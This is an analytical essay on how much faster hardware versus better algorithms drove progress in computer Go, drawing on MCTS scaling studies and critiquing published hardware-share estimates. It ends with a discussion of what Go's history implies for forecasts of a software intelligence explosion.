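The first large study dates from 2008. Grace credits it to the programmer Don Dailey, and Gelly and Silver report that it used many thousands of hours of computer time and that members of the computer Go mailing list collected the data. The study covered the 9×9 board, with a second series on 13×13. The players were GNU Go 3.7.11 and many versions of MoGo and the much weaker FatMan, each version using twice as many playouts as the one before. MoGo's versions ran from 64 playouts a move to about 8.4 million, and each played several thousand games. Doubling the playouts added around 100 Elo points, and the gains shrank as the number of playouts grew.

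Dailey gave FatMan 1,024 playouts a move and MoGo 64 so that the two programs would start at similar strength. At that level, MoGo's better software made up for a sixteenfold difference in playouts, or four doublings.

In *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010) tested an MCTS program on both board sizes by playing it against a copy of itself with half as many playouts. The Elo columns are calculated from the win rates.

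| Playouts per move | 9×9 win rate | 9×9 Elo gain | 19×19 win rate | 19×19 Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 against 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 8,000 against 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 512,000 against 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

The full-board figures look enormous partly because self-play exaggerates them. In *PACHI*, Baudiš and Gailly (2012) measured the exaggeration with their program Pachi. With two processor cores instead of one, it gained 380 Elo points against its old version but only 150 against Fuego, a program with a different search. They call the usual practice of reporting self-play results "rather misleading". One likely cause is that a program predicts its own copy's replies unusually well, as SlugGo predicted GNU Go's.

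Their main experiment therefore tested Pachi on the full board against Fuego 1.1, which was fixed at 550,000 playouts a move. Pachi's playouts went from 15,625 to 8 million, or nine doublings, and each test had 5,000 games. Because Pachi was much stronger at the higher settings, it played White and gave Black extra points. A doubling added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, where the two programs used equal time, and about 50 at the top, with no sign that the gains were about to stop.

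The original Crazy Stone seems to have gained less from extra time. In Coulom's 9×9 matches of 2006, it won 25 percent of its games against GNU Go with 4 minutes a game, 32 percent with 8 minutes and 36 percent with 16. Those results put it 191, 131 and 100 Elo points below GNU Go, so the first doubling of time added 60 points and the second added 31.

With 100 games per match, these gains are very uncertain. For a win rate p over n games, the standard error in Elo points is about

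174 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

which is 40 points at 25 percent and 37 at 32 percent. The error of the difference is √(40² + 37²), or 55 points. The 95 percent range for the first doubling therefore runs from a loss of 47 points to a gain of 167, and for the second from a loss of 71 to a gain of 133. The two doublings together added 91 points, with a range from −15 to 197. Coulom's matches are thus barely compatible with 100 points a doubling.

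### More cores, more machines and human opponents

Adding cores to one machine worked almost as well as using a faster processor. With 22 cores, Pachi reached a given strength 21.7 times as fast as with one.

Separate machines were much less effective. Baudiš and Gailly found that going from 2 machines to 64 added 160 Elo points against Fuego, or 32 per doubling. They raised this to 200 points with "virtual wins", a few imaginary wins added to different moves on each machine so that the machines explore different parts of the tree. The machines communicated over an ordinary network and shared results only for the moves available in the current position. Sharing results from deeper in the tree did not help, and Baudiš and Gailly could not explain why.

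Adding machines to a cluster helped more on the full board than on the small one. Bourki and colleagues report that 32 machines beat a single machine in 95 percent of 19×19 games and 76 percent of 9×9 games. Those results average 103 and 40 Elo points for each of the five doublings, but they come from self-play. On the 9×9 board, 32 machines won only 52 percent of games against 16, which is no detectable gain.

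The extra hardware helped surprisingly little against people. On KGS, Pachi held a rank of 1 dan with 8 threads on one processor and 3 dan on 64 machines with 22 threads each. That is a gain of two ranks from 176 times as many threads, or about seven and a half doublings. In the forum discussion *Go questions*, Coulom guessed that returns diminish even faster against people than between programs, though he had little evidence.

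The two kinds of measurement give very different estimates of the gain from faster processors. If processor speed doubled every two years, it doubled about two and a half times between 2006 and 2011. Baudiš and Gailly found that a handicap stone was worth about 70 Elo points against Fuego. At 100 points per doubling, faster processors would have added three and a half stones, but at Pachi's rate on KGS they would have added only two-thirds of a rank. The second estimate is probably too low, because it includes the inefficiency of the cluster.

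### Better programs gained more from faster machines

A search tree greatly increased the value of extra playouts. In 2003 Oleg, which had no tree, gained 12.7 points on the board when it went from 1,000 to 10,000 playouts and 3.2 from the next tenfold increase. Bouzy and Helmstetter's *Developments on Monte Carlo Go* puts the standard deviation of a 9×9 game's score at roughly 15 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the two gains correspond to win rates of about 80 and 58 percent, or about 240 and 60 Elo points.

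A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so Oleg gained about 73 Elo points per doubling up to 10,000 playouts and 18 per doubling after that. The MCTS program that Bourki and colleagues tested still gained 119 points per doubling at 16,000 playouts and 78 at 256,000. Both sets of figures are from self-play on the 9×9 board, so the comparison is reasonably fair, although Oleg's second gain has a wide margin of error.

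Better playouts had a similar effect. Baudiš and Gailly switched off Pachi's 3×3 patterns, which resemble MoGo's, and measured how much strength it lost on the full board:

| Pachi's playouts per move | Opponent | Elo points lost without patterns |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 | GNU Go | 324 |
| 20,000 | Fuego | 447 |
| 250,000 | Fuego | 502 |

The first row is harder to compare with the others because the opponent changed. At 20,000 playouts, the patterns added more points than four doublings would at 100 points each, and they added at least as many on a faster machine.

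Hardware could even affect which of two programs was stronger. Fuego was 110 Elo points stronger than Pachi at Pachi's lowest setting, about even with it at the middle setting, and three stones weaker at the highest.

Because playouts are biased in capturing races, running more of them could make a program worse. Bourki and colleagues describe a position in which Black has already won a capturing race, so even a beginner can see that another move there wastes a turn. With 1,000 playouts, MoGo correctly played elsewhere every time, but with 30,000 it did so in 58 percent of runs. A version that discarded any playout contradicting a solver for capturing races fell from 93 percent to zero.

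### A new program on an old machine

A programmer in 1993 who knew everything that MoGo's programmers knew in 2007 would still have had slower hardware. Brügmann's workstation ran roughly 100 playouts a second on the 9×9 board, compared with 7,000 to 10,000 for Olga and Oleg ten years later. The difference is six to seven doublings in speed, which at 100 Elo points each would have made that programmer's program 600 to 700 points weaker. Brügmann's 286 PC was about ten doublings behind.

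Gelly and Silver's results suggest a somewhat smaller loss. MoGo's CGOS rating rose by 360 points when its limit changed from 3,000 playouts a move to ten minutes a game, which allowed between 20,000 and 300,000 playouts a move. If the average increase was about 4.7 doublings, each doubling added 77 points, and six or seven doublings would add around 500.

The workstation could still have run about 3,000 playouts in 30 seconds. Gelly and Silver used the same number in their comparisons, so their win rates show how well a 2007 program would have played on 1993 hardware. With patterns, RAVE and prior knowledge, MoGo won 69 percent of its 9×9 games against GNU Go 3.7.10 and reached a rating of 1960 on CGOS. Gelly and Silver put the leading 2006 programs that did not use playouts at 1800 to 1850. A programmer with the right ideas could therefore have written a stronger 9×9 program than these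 in 1993, given half a minute a move.

It helps to set this beside the opposite case, an old program on a new machine:

| Program on the 9×9 board | About 3,000 playouts a move | Later hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Playouts without a tree | Weaker than Oleg in 2003 | Oleg lost to GNU Go 3.2 by 31.5 points on average |
| MoGo, 2007 | Won 69% against GNU Go 3.7.10 | Won 92% with ten minutes a game |

The new program on the old machine beats GNU Go in most games, while the old program on the new machine loses badly to an earlier version of GNU Go. The ideas of 2006 and 2007 therefore added more strength on the small board than a decade of faster hardware did.

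The first versions of these programs, however, would have been weak on 1993 hardware. With uniformly random playouts, MoGo's UCT search won 2 percent of games against GNU Go at 3,000 playouts a move. Crazy Stone used well over 100,000 playouts a move to win 25 percent, and a 1993 computer would have reduced that number by about five doublings. At 45 to 100 Elo points per doubling, its win rate would have fallen to roughly 2 to 8 percent. Even on the small board, a strong program in 1993 would have needed both tree search and the better playouts and RAVE that came within a year or so of these first versions.

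The estimate of 3,000 playouts could be too low or too high. If processors doubled in speed every two years, faster processors account for a factor of 32 in Oleg's eightyfold lead over Gobble on the workstation. Better code may explain the remaining factor of two and a half, and a programmer in 1993 could have written some of that code. But MoGo's patterns slowed its playouts by more than a quarter, so 3,000 of them would have taken about 40 seconds.

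Training the prior knowledge would also have been slow in 1993, but MoGo still won 50 to 60 percent without it.

More recent software needs even fewer playouts. To test a low-power chip, Molom-Ochir, Morris and colleagues (2026) ran a 9×9 tournament in which the search programs used 500 playouts a move (*Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search*). Pachi finished 160 rating points above GNU Go, and Michi-C, another open-source program, 206 above. If these are ordinary Elo points, Pachi should win 72 percent of its games against GNU Go and Michi-C 77 percent. Each pair of players met only 50 times, so the gaps are rough. Brügmann's workstation could have run 500 of Gobble's simple playouts in about five seconds, and his PC could have run them in a minute. The newer programs' playouts would probably have taken longer.

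### The full board was out of reach for longer

On the full board, playouts are about 3.7 times as long, so the workstation would have completed around 27 a second, or 800 in half a minute, to compare 361 possible first moves.

The 2007 version of Crazy Stone, which used learned patterns and progressive widening, won 38 percent of its full-board games against GNU Go with 32 minutes a game. On a machine eighty times slower, the same search would have taken nearly two days. With only 32 minutes on that machine, the program would have lost more than six doublings of computing power. Quadrupling its time had added about 140 Elo points, so the slower machine would have lowered its rating by at least 440 points and its win rate to below 5 percent. The loss would probably have been greater, because a doubling matters more when there are few playouts.

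Pachi's lowest setting is the best case for a slow machine. With about 5,000 playouts a move, it was stronger than GNU Go on the full board, so Baudiš and Gailly made it play White without komi to even the games. On the workstation, 5,000 playouts would have taken at least three minutes a move, or nearly eight hours for one side of a 300-move game. At that pace, a 1993 machine could have played full-board Go better than GNU Go, but only with software from 2011.

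### The computing power needed to improve a program

Faster machines also helped programmers find out which changes worked. Brügmann published twenty test games, which he said were all he had time to play apart from a few he used to adjust the settings.

An improvement in win rate from 50 to 52.5 percent takes at least 1,600 games to detect. The table gives the estimated time for such a test on one machine if two versions of a program played each other on the 9×9 board, with 3,000 playouts a move and 35 moves a side. The last row uses the speed of MoGo's pattern-based playouts in 2006.

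| Machine | One move | One game | 1,600 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brügmann's 286 PC | 6 minutes | 7 hours | 15 months |
| Brügmann's workstation | 30 seconds | 35 minutes | 39 days |
| MoGo's machine in 2006 | 0.7 seconds | 49 seconds | 22 hours |

Most tests also find no improvement. Baudiš and Gailly tuned more than 80 of Pachi's settings and report that at most one experiment in ten improved the program. If each improvement takes ten tests of this size, finding one requires nine days of computing on the 2006 machine and thirteen months on the workstation.

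Even in 2011, testing used up all the computing power developers had. Baudiš and Gailly stopped at 8 million playouts because they lacked the computing power to run 5,000 games of more than nine hours each, over five years of machine time. They also lacked the resources to retest most settings after each improvement, although the value of a setting could change. Virtual wins and a related technique had each added 30 Elo points when they were new. After other changes to Pachi, the two together added less than 10 points per doubling.

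Some developers tried to spread testing over many computers. The web page *Computer Go (..., Baduk, Weiqi)* lists Autotest, a tool by one of Pachi's authors for running such tests automatically on several machines. A forum post, *Open source platform to improve fuego or pachi*, proposed copying a system from computer chess in which volunteers' computers play games between two versions of a program. According to the post, this had made the chess program Stockfish the second strongest in the world within a few months. On a rating list, that gain would appear to come entirely from better software, although it depended on a great deal of donated hardware.

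Slow machines would have made it very hard to tune a program in 1993, but a programmer who thought of RAVE could have tested it overnight. RAVE was worth at least 200 Elo points, and an improvement that large shows up in about sixteen games, which would have taken a little over nine hours on the 1993 workstation. The gain from MoGo's patterns, about 490 points, would have shown up even sooner.

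## Published estimates of the hardware share and the arguments built on them

Two studies have estimated how much hardware contributed to progress in computer Go. In 2013 Grace concluded that faster hardware could account for about half of the progress. In 2022 Thompson, Ge and Manso reported in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that computing power explains 49 percent of the variation in Go programs' strength. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't confirm either one, and neither is a reliable estimate of the hardware share.

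### Grace's estimate of one half

Grace estimates how much of a field's total progress faster hardware would have produced and credits the rest to software. For Go, she put total progress at about one stone a year for three decades, based on the Ing Challenge, ranks on KGS, and estimates of older programs' strength by David Fotland and the Go website Sensei's Library. She estimated the effect of hardware from scaling studies of MoGo, FatMan and Pachi, in which doubling the playouts added roughly 100 Elo points.

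Grace does not show the final calculation for Go, but it is easy to reconstruct. If processors double in speed every two years, hardware adds about 50 Elo points a year. If a stone is worth 100 points, that is half of the yearly progress of one stone. The hardware share depends heavily on the value of a stone. It is 29 percent at 174 points, the value for a 1 dan player under the old European formula, and 98 percent at 51 points, the value for a 10 kyu player under the 2020 proposal. Grace claims only that the data are consistent with a half, and she calls her report a collection of "first glances".

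A bigger problem is that the scaling curves come from programs that relied on playouts, and the strong ones used MCTS, which dates from 2006. For more than twenty of the thirty years Grace covers, programs were knowledge-based and gained little from extra computing time. If hardware added half a stone a year from 2006 to 2013 and nothing before that, it supplied three and a half of the thirty stones, or about 12 percent.

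The estimate of the hardware share is unreliable, because changing one assumption lowers it from 50 to 12 percent. The 12 percent figure is probably too low. Faster machines let the older programs run more local searches, and many later programmers moved to machines with dozens of processors, so their computing power grew faster than processor speed.

Grace had better evidence for chess, where she could compare an old and a new version of one program on equal hardware. Rybka 4.1 was about 200 Elo points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, so the software had clearly improved. Her report has no such comparison for Go.

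### What the 49 percent measures

Thompson, Ge and Manso compared the ratings of Go programs with the speed of their hardware. Records from before 1990 were too poor to use, which left 104 observations. The line that fits them best is

Elo = 1,501 + 246 × log₁₀(computing power)

with computing power in billions of floating-point operations per second. A tenfold increase therefore goes with a gain of 246 points, or 74 per doubling. This is close to what the scaling studies found, and almost the same as the 242 points per tenfold increase in chess. But the Go programs are scattered widely around the line. The typical distance from it is about 400 points, or four ranks on the European scale, compared with 180 points in chess.

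The figure of 49 percent is the R² of this line:

R² = 1 − (variation around the line / total variation)

Variation here means the sum of squared differences, from the line in the first case and from the average rating in the second. R² is 0.49 for Go and 0.88 for chess. Thompson and his co-authors treat R² as the share of the improvement that computing power explains.

Two invented cases show why this is a mistake. In the first, faster machines do nothing for Go programs, new ideas add exactly 100 Elo points every year, and computing power happens to double every year. Every program then lies exactly on a line with a slope of 332 points per tenfold increase in computing power, and R² is 1. In the second, faster machines are the only reason programs improve, but each year has some good programmers and some bad ones. The programs then scatter around the line, and R² might well be 0.49.

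The lower R² in Go therefore shows that Go programs on similar machines had very different ratings, not that ideas mattered more there than in chess. Some of that scatter is measurement error, because many of the ratings are based on a few handicap games. The chess figures also measure computing power in positions per second, which depends on the program's efficiency as well as the machine. Even in chess, an R² of 0.88 is consistent with large gains from better software. Thompson and his co-authors cite a study in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz processor from 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to reach that level.

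The slope of the line implies a different hardware share than R² does. Thompson and his co-authors write that the computing power of Go programs grew about a hundred-billion-fold after 1990, which is eleven tenfold increases. At 246 Elo points each, these add up to about 2,700 points. The average trend in strength was 84 points a year, or 2,520 points over thirty years. On these numbers, computing power accounts for slightly more than all of the progress.

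Other figures in the same paper imply slower growth in computing power. If computing power grew by a little less than a factor of two each year, the slope accounts for 71 of the 84 points a year, or 85 percent. A 390-million-fold increase gives about 2,100 points, or 90 percent of the trend over the 28 years of data. The paper's figures therefore yield at least four estimates of the hardware share, from 49 percent to more than 100 percent.

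The strongest programs also distort the slope, because their ratings come from a different scale. In an undergraduate thesis also called *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Manso explains that he used the developers' own ratings for programs above the top of the European scale. AlphaGo Zero's rating in the data is therefore more than 5100. One amateur rank equals 100 points on the European scale and 230 on DeepMind's, so the programs with the most hardware got more generous ratings, which makes the line steeper.

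### Did computing power cause the gains?

Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Thompson and his co-authors know this, and they give two arguments that the link is causal. They point out that engineers test whether more computation helps before they pay for it. Weather forecasters, for example, can let a calculation run for two hours when it normally has to finish in one, and check whether the forecast improves. They also argue that people would not have paid for ever more expensive machines, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth across the five fields in the study, unless they had good reason to expect better results.

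The scaling studies show clearly that more computation makes a program stronger if it already uses MCTS. The same experiment on GNU Go, with deeper reading in place of more playouts, showed little gain on the full board. The gains measured on MCTS programs therefore can't explain the progress of other kinds of program.

Spending on Go hardware suggests that ideas also drove the growth in computing power. The cost of the hardware peaked in 2008, when MoGo ran on supercomputers, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo. Thompson and his co-authors attribute the first peak mainly to MCTS. MoGo's programmers had an algorithm that could use a supercomputer, so they found one to run it on. In a regression with computing power as the only explanatory variable, all the gains in strength that followed count as effects of computing power.

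As a further check, Thompson and his co-authors looked at the changes from each observation to the next. A tenfold jump in computing power was associated with a gain of 209 Elo points, which supports a causal link, though R² was only 0.24. When computing power stayed the same, the expected gain was 1 point, with a standard error of 35. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large contribution from better programs. A gain of 25 points a step would have been too small to detect, but over the 103 steps it would have added up to almost 2,600 points, as much as the whole trend.

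A footnote in Manso's thesis defines the contribution of computing power to include algorithms that work well only with enough computation. The 2022 paper's conclusion similarly treats computing power as "implicitly" including the algorithm changes needed to harness it. By this definition, much of what MCTS added counts as hardware. The definition is reasonable for economists who want to know what would happen if computers stopped getting faster, but it can't settle how much of the progress in Go came from insight, because it assigns the disputed part to hardware in advance.

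### Why the order of counting changes the shares

A better program is sometimes worth a fixed multiple of computing power. If a new program always plays as well as the old one would on a machine four times as fast, the improvement equals two doublings, and adding these to the doublings from new hardware gives the total from which to calculate each share. In a 2026 newsletter on software progress, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, draws this case as two parallel lines on a graph of capability against computing power. If the new program also gains more from each doubling, its line is steeper, and the distance between the lines depends on where one measures it.

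A program gains more from extra playouts if it has a search tree. Oleg, which had no tree, gained about 60 Elo points on the 9×9 board when it went from 10,000 playouts to 100,000. Bourki and colleagues' published figures suggest that an MCTS program gains about 380 points over the same range. Nobody measured how much stronger a tree made a program like Oleg at 10,000 playouts, so the 200 points in the table is an assumption.

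| | Old machine (10,000 playouts) | New machine (100,000 playouts) |
|---|---|---|
| Old program, no tree | 0 | 60 |
| New program, with a tree | 200 | 580 |

Hardware gets credit for 60 of the 580 points (10 percent) if the machine is counted first, and for 380 (66 percent) if the program is counted first.

The total gain has three parts:

580 = 60 + 200 + 320

The new machine alone adds 60 points, and the new program alone adds 200. Using both adds another 320, because the new program gains about 96 more points per doubling than the old one and the new machine provides 3.3 doublings. Those 320 points can't be divided into a program share and a hardware share, since they depend on both.

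Researchers who study language models have the same difficulty. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. In the Go example, this method credits hardware with (60 + 380) / 2 = 220 points, or 38 percent. It treats both factors equally, but it is a convention, and no experiment could show that 38 percent is right and 10 percent wrong.

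The shares also depend on the starting point. Ho and colleagues attributed 41 percent of the improvement between a 2012 language model and a 2016 one to better algorithms, but 5 percent of the improvement between a 2018 model and GPT-2, released in 2019. They note that computing power and algorithms improved at the same time in their data, which makes their effects hard to separate. The same difficulty arises in Go.

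Computers became much faster between 1993 and 2006, but most Go programs had no use for the extra playouts until tree search arrived. Counting the gains in that historical order gives tree search nearly all the credit for the jump in playing strength. It also understates the contribution of hardware, because tree search improved play far more in 2006 than it would have in 1993.

Reporting how old programs perform on new hardware, and new programs on old hardware, avoids the problem because it doesn't require estimating shares. Ho and colleagues describe a test of this kind for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. The experimenters ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems. In 9×9 Go, rough evidence suggests that the new program on the old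 machine would play better than the old program on the new machine.

### Can ideas alone drive progress in AI?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Grace's report because of a debate about the future of AI. If AI systems take over AI research, they might improve their own software, become better researchers, and improve it again, faster each time, in what is called a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI explains that in the usual model, the outcome depends on the returns to research. Progress accelerates if doubling all the research effort so far more than doubles the software's efficiency, and dies out if efficiency less than doubles. The model assumes that research can make progress without much new hardware, and the history of Go offers some evidence on whether it can.

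The history of computer Go fairly strongly supports the view that insight is enough. Two small groups invented MCTS within months of each other, and a 1993 workstation could have run the 2007 version of MoGo well enough to beat GNU Go on the small board, so for at least ten years the field mainly lacked the idea.

The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) makes an argument of this type about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots. It says that the switch to the transformer, the neural network design these models use, made a huge difference, but that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. The post takes this as support for the view that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach allows and then need a new one. Its author expects that a future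 approach to AI will need little computation, and that progress will then be sudden.

The view that researchers soon run out of large improvements within an approach looks wrong for Go. Programs did improve quickly after 2006, slow down around 2012, and jump again when neural networks arrived, which roughly fits that view, but the improvements within each approach were very large. Patterns, RAVE and prior knowledge added about 800 Elo points to MoGo's original tree search at 3,000 playouts a move. At 77 to 100 points per doubling of speed, getting the same gain from hardware would take a machine at least 250 times faster. KataGo later cut the computation needed for training by a factor of fifty compared with ELF OpenGo. In MoGo's case, though, a handful of people found most of the improvements in about a year.

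KataGo also allows a bolder version of the argument from insight. Its training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. If these processors doubled in speed every two years, the same training on 2006 hardware would have taken about 180 processor-years, or two years on 90 processors. Graphics processors probably improved faster than that, so the true figure could be several times higher. A large company could still have done the training if anyone had known what to build.

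### Ideas that pay off only at scale

A correct idea can also be nearly useless until computers are fast enough. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that most of the measured progress in language-model algorithms came from such ideas. (Thompson co-authored both this paper and Ho's.) Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computation it then needed.

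The changes tested in this way usually saved less than half of the computation each, and together they improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Because their effects overlapped, the actual combined gain over an older type of network called an LSTM was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

The gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grew with the target accuracy. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the scale of 2023 models and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from two changes whose value grows with computation: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The extrapolation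 is the weak point, because the largest models of 2023 used more than 100,000 times as much computation as any LSTM in the experiments.

MCTS is a good example of an idea that needs scale. With uniformly random playouts, MoGo's tree search won 2 percent of its games against GNU Go at 3,000 playouts a move, and 41 percent in a separate test at 70,000. A programmer who tried it on a slow machine would have had good reason to give up. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers can miss important algorithms because the benefit is hard to see in a small test.

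They also show that measured progress depends on the baseline. The same series of language models can improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Something similar would have happened in Go if every programmer had stopped work in 2006. In the example above, a program with tree search gains 96 Elo points more per doubling of processor speed than a program without it. Processor speed doubled about two and a half times between 2006 and 2011, so the lead of MCTS would have grown by about 240 points. Anyone who compared the programs with Oleg would have recorded this as five years of algorithmic progress, although the algorithms had not changed.

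Epoch AI thinks this makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, though still possible. Most forecasts attribute all software progress to research effort, and perhaps to the computation researchers use for experiments. If much of it came instead from running a few old ideas on larger machines, research without new machines would achieve less than the forecasts assume. Epoch AI also notes that part of the progress came from better training data and may depend less on scale.

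In Go, scale and further ideas seem able to replace each other to some extent. Patterns, RAVE and prior knowledge made MoGo's tree search strong even at 3,000 playouts a move. Gundlach and colleagues also infer that the organisations with the most computing power gain the most from new algorithms. That did not happen with MCTS in 2008, when Crazy Stone on eight cores did about as well against professionals as MoGo on 800.

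### Experiments as the bottleneck

An idea that runs on a cheap machine may still take a lot of computing power to discover. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If so, researchers have to test their ideas in large, expensive runs, and the supply of computing power limits how fast they can learn which ideas work. AI systems doing the research would face the same limit, however clever they were.

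Nobody could have predicted many results in computer Go without testing, such as stronger playout policies making the search weaker. Earlier tests also helped KataGo train with relatively little compute, since Wu could start from a method that DeepMind and Facebook had already tested using enormous amounts of it.

Faster testing explains the slow accumulation of small gains better than it explains the jump of 2006. Even in 1993, testing an improvement as large as RAVE would have taken only one night. Fast computers mattered more for confirming small gains and eliminating bad ideas.
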